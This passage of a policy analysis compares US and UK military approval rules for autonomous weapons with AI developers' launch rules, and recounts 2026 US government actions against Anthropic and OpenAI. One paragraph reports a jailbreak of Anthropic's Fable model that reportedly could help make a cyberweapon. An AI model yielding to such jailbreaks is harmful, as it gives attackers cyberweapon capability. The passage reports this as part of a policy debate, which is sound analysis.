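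The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any software that is not itself a weapon system, so a program that recommends targets to a human officer can fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system and updating the definition to match.

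This gap matters for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic build. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that no frontier model is publicly known to be part of an autonomous weapon. When officers use such a model to summarise intelligence or draft plans, the directive gives the three senior officials no role. Instead, an authorising official usually decides whether to accept the cybersecurity risk of running the software on a military network.

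### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. A waiver lets a weapon proceed without the three approvals. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole.

The Deputy Secretary's waiver for urgent need removes only the senior approvals and the checks those officials must make. The duties to test the weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere in the directive and stay in force. The Pentagon's director of operational testing must also still evaluate whether weapons under that office's oversight have met the testing standards. But the three officials who would have decided on the weapon no longer have to check the results. The directive doesn't define urgent need, require written reasons or set an expiry date, so a waiver granted in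 a crisis could last for the weapon's whole service life.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains a stricter waiver for a different purpose. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, but allows exceptions. Each exception lasts a year at most, and the head of the agency must personally report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The memorandum therefore requires stricter documentation for keeping such a company than the directive does for fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review.

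### What the public knows about actual reviews

There is almost no public record of the directive's use. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023), which had received that statement, suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The exemptions make the first explanation quite plausible, because a military service could design a weapon to fit one of them.

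The record since 2019 is no clearer. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive to specific weapons. There is no public count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 also requires notifying lawmakers of waivers, so members of Congress may know much more than the public.

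It is not certain which version of the directive is in force. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The department hadn't published a replacement by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest public text. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the rules without announcing it, as it had recently done with another document. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military approved new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, and the doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them.

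Critics worried about the speed of the rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would protect American troops from autonomous weapons and from AI systems that recommend targets. A Senate bill would write human oversight of these weapons into law, but also make it policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of the bill's language in June. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* recounts that Senate Democrats blocked the larger defence bill in July over the war with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a final version in November. Until Congress acts, the Pentagon can rewrite or cancel the three approvals by itself.

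### How the size of a risk selects the signatory

Senior reviewers decide whether the military should have a weapon at all. The Pentagon uses a safety standard called MIL-STD-882E for the hazards of operating a system, including ordinary vehicles and aircraft. Engineers list everything that could cause an accident and rate each hazard by severity and probability.

The four severity levels range from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic accident causes at least one death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The standard describes the probability levels in words, but an appendix suggests the numbers below, which can apply to the lifetime of a single item.

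| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The acquisition rules set out who can accept each level of risk. The programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition executive. (The Pentagon began replacing programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives" in late 2025.) A representative of the troops who will use the system must also formally agree to any serious or high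 risk.

Suppose the Army wants an AI-controlled gun that protects a base from drones, and engineers estimate a 0.4% chance that one gun will fire at a friendly aircraft during its service life. Such an accident could kill the crew, so its severity is classed as catastrophic. A probability of 0.4% is classed as occasional. The combination is high risk in the matrix, so the Army's acquisition executive has to sign.

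The engineers then add a device that checks for a friendly aircraft's identification signal and prevents 95% of these mistakes. The probability falls to

0.004 × 0.05 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

The probability of the accident is now classed as remote, which makes the risk serious. The programme executive officer can accept a serious risk, but the troops' representative still has to agree. The engineers would have to make the accident another 200 times less likely to bring the risk down to medium, which the programme manager could accept.

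The figure of 0.02% also has to come from somewhere. If testers simulate many service lives and see no accident, they need about 3/0.0002 = 15,000 of them to be 95% confident that the true probability is no higher. The simulations would also have to resemble real combat. And if the Army buys 500 guns that fail independently, the chance that at least one fires at a friendly aircraft is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^500 ≈ 9.5%.

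The category therefore depends partly on whether engineers count one gun or all of them. Programme staff who want to avoid needing the most senior signature can also look for ways to lower an estimate from 0.11% to 0.09%. The hypothetical model that scored 48% against a limit of 50% raised the same problem, but here the estimate determines who judges the risk as well as what safeguards it needs.

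### Why software gets a separate test

The standard doesn't rely on such estimates for software, because nobody can calculate a program's chance of failure from the record of older programs. Instead, it bases the required analysis and testing on how much control the software has and how bad a failure could be. If the gun's software can fire before anyone could intervene, it falls into the most demanding group, and engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If they omit any of this work, the programme manager must either fund the missing work or seek acceptance of a high risk.

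This rule is useful for AI because it sends a decision to someone more senior when the risk is poorly understood. Engineers can read the code that runs a neural network, but its behaviour comes mostly from millions or billions of learned numbers that they cannot check line by line. An honest team might have to report that its analysis was incomplete and ask for approval at the most senior level. A developer could apply the same rule to a model it doesn't know how to test properly, instead of being reassured because tests found nothing bad.

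The matrix itself would suit frontier models poorly. Its worst category begins at one death or $10 million, while OpenAI's framework covers disasters thousands of times larger. An accident that kills one person and one that kills a million would get the same severity rating, and a programme manager could accept the risk of either if its probability were just below one in a million. The standard also covers accidents, whereas many of the dangers in company frameworks come from deliberate misuse. A company that copied the matrix would need more severity levels at the top and a separate method for deliberate attacks.

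### Orders to remove barriers

Hegseth has pushed the department to approve AI faster. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the department must remove obstacles in areas such as data sharing, network authorisation, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. The strategy creates a barrier-removal body that may waive non-statutory requirements. The stated reason is that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment".

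Most of the rules described above, including Directive 3000.09, MIL-STD-882E and the assignment of signatures, are the department's own policy rather than statute. Congress requires operational testing of major weapons before full production, and nobody in the Pentagon can waive the law of war. Within those limits, the strategy appears to let officials waive a great deal. Only the Deputy Secretary can grant a waiver under Directive 3000.09, and the strategy doesn't specify which procedure would apply if the barrier-removal body wanted to skip a senior review. The department has not published a list of the waivers granted under the strategy.

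Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo gives every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and an escalation route. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Officials issue temporary or conditional approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days after the reviewers receive the information they need.

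The memo's escalation procedure is better than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published for a launch, because a question that gets no response moves up the chain. Neither the SAG nor the chief executive has a deadline, so a question can wait indefinitely.

The memo also changes who has to explain a decision. An official who refuses a request must document the reason and send it to a joint task force, according to the Pentagon announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memo has no matching rule for approvals, although the ordinary rules on risk acceptance still apply. A busy official may therefore find it easier to approve a doubtful request. The override record set out earlier creates the opposite incentive, because the person who wanted to go ahead had to give reasons.

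The memo's approach is easier to defend on a military base than in a company. An enemy drone can kill soldiers while a request waits for an answer, so the loss from delay, *C* in the earlier calculations, may include deaths. A developer that postpones a model by two weeks mostly loses revenue, although its customers also go without the model's defensive uses. The Pentagon therefore has a stronger case for an urgent waiver than a chief executive trying to meet a launch date, though that case is weaker for weapons that are not needed soon.

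The official responsible for fielding most unmanned systems quickly now reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, who can waive the senior review. In July 2026, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), gave that official, the portfolio manager, authority over the systems' development, purchase and fielding. The portfolio manager can't request a waiver under the directive, but the under secretary whose office provides the manager's administrative support can.

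### Britain's broader directive

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. They cover AI across the ministry, from weapons to office software, including the planning and target-recommendation tools that the American directive can leave out. They put into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, including human responsibility and reliability.

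Each main British defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether its projects follow the rules. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their systems, and more serious risks need approval at a higher level, which can mean ministers. As in the American matrix, the level of risk determines who must sign, but the British system considers ethical as well as physical risk. This makes it harder to apply consistently, because no test result can show that an ethical risk is "major", whereas an accident with an estimated probability of 0.4% can be classed as "occasional".

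British weapons reviews also have a firmer legal basis than American ones, because Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, a treaty whose Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States is not a party and carries out its legal reviews as a matter of its own policy. On human control, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, treats such national formulas as different policies based on the same body of law.

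British experience also shows the limits of safety paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, as OpenAI now wants its training runs to have. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". He also found that people had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Britain afterwards made named "duty holders" personally responsible for risks to life. A duty holder who cannot make a risk tolerable must refer it to someone more senior, if necessary up to the Secretary of State.

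The ministry has released little about how JSP 936 works in practice. It is not public how many projects have gone to ministers, or whether a Responsible AI Senior Officer has ever stopped one.

### The two chains side by side

The table compares the American military rules with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | US military | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The Constitution, statutes and the department's own directives | Company law and the company's own framework |
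| Duty to obey | Service members must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones | Employees can refuse and may lose their jobs, or can resign |
| Who signs | Officials identified by post, for autonomous weapons and for each safety hazard | The chief executive or a designee at OpenAI, the chief executive and the RSO at Anthropic, with no required signature for accepting a risk |
| Delegation | By rank and level of risk | At OpenAI, to anyone the chief executive designates |
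| Waivers | Deputy Secretary for the senior review, and a separate body for other internal rules | No general waiver, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without the SAG |
| Secrecy | Classified or unpublished decisions | Published reports with redactions |
| Outside review | Congress, its watchdog and an inspector general | Reviewers the company admits, and regulators under new laws |
| Penalty for a bypass | Possible court-martial for service members, and dismissal for civilians | Possible dismissal, and company fines under some laws |

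The difference in authority affects what happens when a decision-maker is unavailable. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so a military organisation should always know who takes over. OpenAI's framework has no order of succession for a chief executive who can't be reached. Rank also limits delegation in a way that both sides can check. A programme manager who signs for a high risk has clearly exceeded the limit, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a designee had exceeded theirs.

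The duty to obey orders can work against safety. Soldiers can't use an order as a defence if any person of ordinary sense would know it was unlawful, but an order to field a poorly tested weapon is often lawful, even when it is unwise. A military tester who thinks a gun isn't ready can object, including in writing, but then has to obey a lawful order to hand it over. An OpenAI engineer who thinks a model isn't ready can resign the same day. When many of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023, they reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman within days. No group of officers could lawfully put that kind of pressure on the Pentagon.

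Penalties are more severe in the military than in companies, but they don't cover every rule or every official. A service member who violates a lawful general order can face up to two years' confinement. Some rules in a directive are only guidance, so that charge doesn't apply to them, and prosecutors might have to prove dereliction of duty instead. The under secretaries who approve autonomous weapons are civilians and normally not subject to military law. No one is publicly known to have been punished for bypassing a review under Directive 3000.09. Companies can face fines under the EU's AI Act and the new state laws, but an executive who bypasses a review would mostly risk losing their job.

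### Are military procedures stricter?

People who want companies to adopt military-style approval usually have the military's written rules in mind, which are stricter than company rules in several ways. Three officials from different parts of the Pentagon must approve an autonomous weapon, the service must justify any exemption in writing, and accepting a serious hazard requires both a senior official's signature and the consent of the people who will use the system. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive can launch a model even if the entire Safety Advisory Group (SAG) objects.

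In practice, however, the directive's strictest procedure applied to no weapon for roughly the first six years, by the Pentagon's own account. A review with three vetoes provides no protection if every weapon qualifies for an exemption. The directive may still have influenced weapon design if engineers kept a human in charge of target selection to avoid the review, but the public cannot check whether they did.

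In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found other weaknesses. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six 2021 principles for responsible AI. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

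Three officials who don't know about monitoring are a bad sign in a department whose rules depend on it, although ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the officials were describing their own work. Few people are available to help them. The division that helps to teach the principles had permission to hire 10 staff in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's independent testing office, which judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions, has also shrunk, after Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 people to 46 in May 2025. If the testers have too little time, senior officials will know less about the risks they accept, which makes their approval a weaker safeguard.

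GAO's report also shows an advantage of government oversight. GAO works for Congress and has a legal right to examine the department's records, while METR's close access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's consent. Yet the public learned more about Astra's weaknesses within days of its launch than it has learned about any senior review of an autonomous weapon in 14 years. Some military secrecy is necessary because an enemy could exploit a published weakness, but a yearly count of reviews and waivers would reveal almost nothing an enemy could use.

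The military procedure is therefore stricter about who must answer for a decision, but the available evidence doesn't show that it stops more bad decisions. Civilian agencies don't offer a simple model either. The Department of Homeland Security recently let its chief AI officer waive even its bans on certain uses of AI, provided the officer documents the reasons and stays within the law, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

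The military rule most valuable to an AI developer may be the least known, which is that users must agree before an official accepts a serious risk. A programme executive officer who accepts the 0.02% chance of an accident with the gun will probably never stand near it, so the rules require someone to represent the troops. When a company releases a model, its chief executive accepts the risk for millions of people who have no representative in the decision. Choosing a representative would be hard because a model could harm many people who never use it. The military rule has the same gap, since nobody represents the civilians who live near the base.

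## When a government overrides a developer

A government can intervene in a release decision after the company has made it. During 2026 the US government asked AI developers to change their plans, stopped buying from one that refused its terms, and ordered the same company to cut off access to two models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system whose framework the Trump administration had not published as of October. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

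### Requests, purchases, orders and statutory powers

Governments intervene in four main ways, shown here for the invented company that plans to launch its model on Thursday.

| Form | What the government does | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An agency asks the chief executive to postpone the launch | The launch can lawfully go ahead |
| Condition of purchase | A ministry will buy the model only if the company changes it or its terms of use | The ministry buys from someone else |
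| Order | An official forbids the launch under a general law, such as one on exports | The company breaks the law, unless a court sets the order aside |
| Statutory power to withdraw | A regulator removes the model from the market under a law written for AI models | The company faces the penalties in that law |

Strictly speaking, only an order or a statutory withdrawal is an override, because a company can refuse a request or an offer to buy. But a request is hard to refuse when it comes from officials who issued an order to a competitor two weeks earlier.

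### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. The public launch may come later than this limited release.

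The order's stated reason is that advanced AI brings new national security considerations. The order relies on the president's general authority and existing agency powers, and it creates no rights that companies can enforce in court. It gives a developer no way to appeal the NSA director's classification, though the developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

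Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, and the White House kept it secret. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework doesn't cover open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A government cannot recall those models once they are public, so seeing them before release would be especially useful. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American programme was unlikely to reach their developers anyway.

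One clause prohibits reading the framework section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

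The government and Anthropic agree that there was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, but disagree about how much it mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated that the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to repair the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says a tester found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

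Anthropic complied, but said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It also repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for this power in an essay shortly before the letter arrived.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department doesn't publish these letters. Just Security describes them as an established tool, usually aimed at specific foreign parties, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. After Bloomberg published the text, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by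 parties from specified countries, including China and Russia, though the letter covered foreigners from all countries and identified no such use. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The main legal doubt is whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a user of Fable never sees its parameters or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

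Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign developers copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the reply weak because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, from which a determined engineer can also reconstruct source code. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower basis, that particular answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. That might justify blocking those answers, but blocking all foreign use would require showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

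The routes of appeal were poor. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that an agency exceeded its powers. A company can also ask the under secretary who runs the export bureau to reconsider. Anthropic negotiated instead. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models are informational materials, which a related sanctions law protects.

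In late June Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press reported, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the letter. According to DW, the company had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That aim is much vaguer than repairing a jailbreak and gives other developers little idea of what would trigger another letter. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the agreement binds only Anthropic, and that business customers who relied on the models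 had no notice and no say.

R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the letter the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. That is fair in substance. Legally, though, the disclaimer limits only what the order's framework section authorises, and Commerce was using a different law, so the promise of a voluntary system never covered the letter.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

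OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. Instead it gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, and chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news". PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that the White House approved the participants and that its science policy and cybersecurity offices took part in the consultations.

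The government cited no law and has published no finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous. OpenAI had agreed to the limits, so there was no order to appeal. The company objected to making such government access "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), but thought cooperation was the best way to widen access to the model. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

Conner's earlier article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, treats the order to Anthropic as an implicit threat behind the request to OpenAI. The sequence of events supports that reading, although a company might have agreed to a two-week delay anyway to stay on good terms with a large customer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the voluntary programme had become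 a mandatory approval process.

### The request to pause cryptography research

A request in December concerned how companies use their models internally, rather than whether they launch them. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German press coverage, describes a milder request, under which the research would continue only in tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. The reported cause was a new and valid discovery, separate from the theoretical results Anthropic had just published, that could weaken encryption now in use.

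On 5 December the two companies issued a rare joint statement. They said they had each found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, had promptly told the government, and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They also wrote that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", and appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately answer questions from AFP, the news agency behind that report. No legal basis is public, and again the companies had nothing to appeal.

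If the companies did turn down a full pause, their refusal is the clearest sign so far that a developer can still say no to a government request. Their position was stronger than OpenAI's in June because two rivals answered together and the NSA has no general power to halt private research.

### Powers written for AI models

The European Commission has the kind of power that Anthropic says it would accept. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

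The Commission would usually begin by demanding documents, and it can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert about a systemic risk. The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers safeguards, and the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. If the Commission takes a formal measure, it has to state its grounds and, unless the case is too urgent, give the company at least 10 working days to respond. The company can then challenge the measure in the EU's courts, though the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

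These steps address many of the complaints about the June letter, but the standard for using the power is broad. The Act lets the Commission order extra safeguards only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For withdrawal, the most serious measure, the article adds no test beyond "necessary and appropriate". Developers do not need permission to launch a model, so the Commission would normally act on one that Europeans were already using.

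The Article 93 power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. By early December 2026, no use of the power had been made public.

The American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely on disclosure and fines, and none lets a state agency block a release. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act omits it. A state could still ask a judge for an injunction under its general laws, as California is doing in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in. Unless the judge granted emergency relief, the ruling would probably come long after the launch.

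### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's other conflict with the government began over a $200 million contract it signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its models were the first from a leading developer to run on classified government networks. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

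The Pentagon would not accept the exceptions. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label previously associated with foreign adversaries. The department's technology chief gave it 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. These measures went well beyond a condition of purchase because they also limited what other companies could buy for defence work. But the government didn't override Anthropic's decision, since the two restrictions stayed in place and the Pentagon gave up the product.

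Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and has received opposite answers.

| Date in 2026 | California federal court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | Judges decline to suspend the designation but promise a fast decision |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down the designation under the law before this court | |
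| 25 September | | Judges uphold the designation under the other law, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, if necessary by the full court |
| 18 November | | The government opposes the rehearing |

The difference lies partly in the wording of the laws. The California case concerned a statute about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith didn't fit that description. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) also quotes her finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it.

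The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

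In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also says that Hegseth skipped the statute's notice and response procedures, that the decision conflicts with the court's own precedents, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. For now, contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work, though the September ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions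 of dollars in business.

### May a supplier restrict lawful military use?

The Pentagon's side can be put as a short argument.

1. Laws and elected officials determine what the armed forces may do.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own judgment for theirs.
3. An AI developer can build the restriction into the model, so troops may discover it only when the model refuses an instruction.
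4. The military should therefore buy only models that are available for every lawful use.

Anthropic's Amodei agrees that the military must make operational decisions and has said that the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A restriction also doesn't by itself replace the government's judgment. If the Pentagon wants an autonomous drone, it can buy the software elsewhere, and the drone will be just as lawful. This argument is weaker when only one seller's product already works on classified networks, as was briefly the case with Anthropic's.

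The worry about unexpected refusals is stronger. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance might also refuse to search thousands of captured enemy messages, because the two tasks can look alike. An officer in the middle of an operation has no time to argue with the model. Clear contract terms and testing would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. But a restriction can also alert the buyer to a model's limits. Amodei argues that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and if he is right, the buyer is safer for hearing it from the people who know the model best.

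If accepted in full, the argument would give the Pentagon a reason not to buy Claude, but it would not obviously justify stopping a contractor from using Claude to draft routine documents for a defence project, where a refusal would be a nuisance at most. The majority's reasoning also affects release decisions. Developers train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and these safeguards, too, keep a model from doing tasks that its developer wants to prevent. If motive is irrelevant, an agency that wanted a model without such safeguards might also call its developer a supply-chain risk.

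### How much power the government should have

There is a good case for letting a government overrule a developer. Officials, unlike executives, are supposed to consider harm to people outside the company. Intelligence agencies may also know that an attacker is already exploiting a weakness that a model has just found. And a government can impose the same delay on every domestic competitor, which removes the excuse that a rival would launch anyway. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts review before release in principle, noting that governments have for decades reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

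That last advantage disappears if the government acts against one company. The earlier test for an emergency stop, *p* × *H* > *C*, assumed that stopping the model would prevent all the harm. If attackers could cause much of the same harm with another model, only a share *s* of it is preventable, and the condition becomes *p* × *H* × *s* > *C*. If they could cause 90% of the harm with other models, *s* is 0.1, and the chance of real danger needed to justify a stop rises from 2% in the earlier example to 20%. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities was therefore central to whether the order made sense. Yet the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

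The same selectivity adds to the suspicion of political motives. Commerce acted while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, and Hegseth publicly welcomed the letter. But two weeks later the White House limited OpenAI's model, though it had no comparable feud with OpenAI. The June order may well have been a sincere response to a security scare. Still, it is hard to ask companies to rely on officials' good faith after Lin found retaliation in the Pentagon dispute, even though the Washington judges disagreed. As an example of what secret rules would allow, Conner describes one political party getting early access to a powerful model before an election while the other does not.

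Secrecy is easier to defend than favouritism. If the NSA published its reasons for pausing cryptography research, attackers might learn where to look. That risk justifies hiding technical details from the public, but hardly justifies hiding the rules. De Mooy points out that export controls have long used published limits, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. With a similar public threshold for a model's hacking ability, developers would know when to expect a review. Where even the reasons for a decision are sensitive, a judge with a security clearance could read them.

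American law already restricts systems that require official permission to publish. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proof there. Whether a model's parameters count as speech is unsettled, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include such protections either way.

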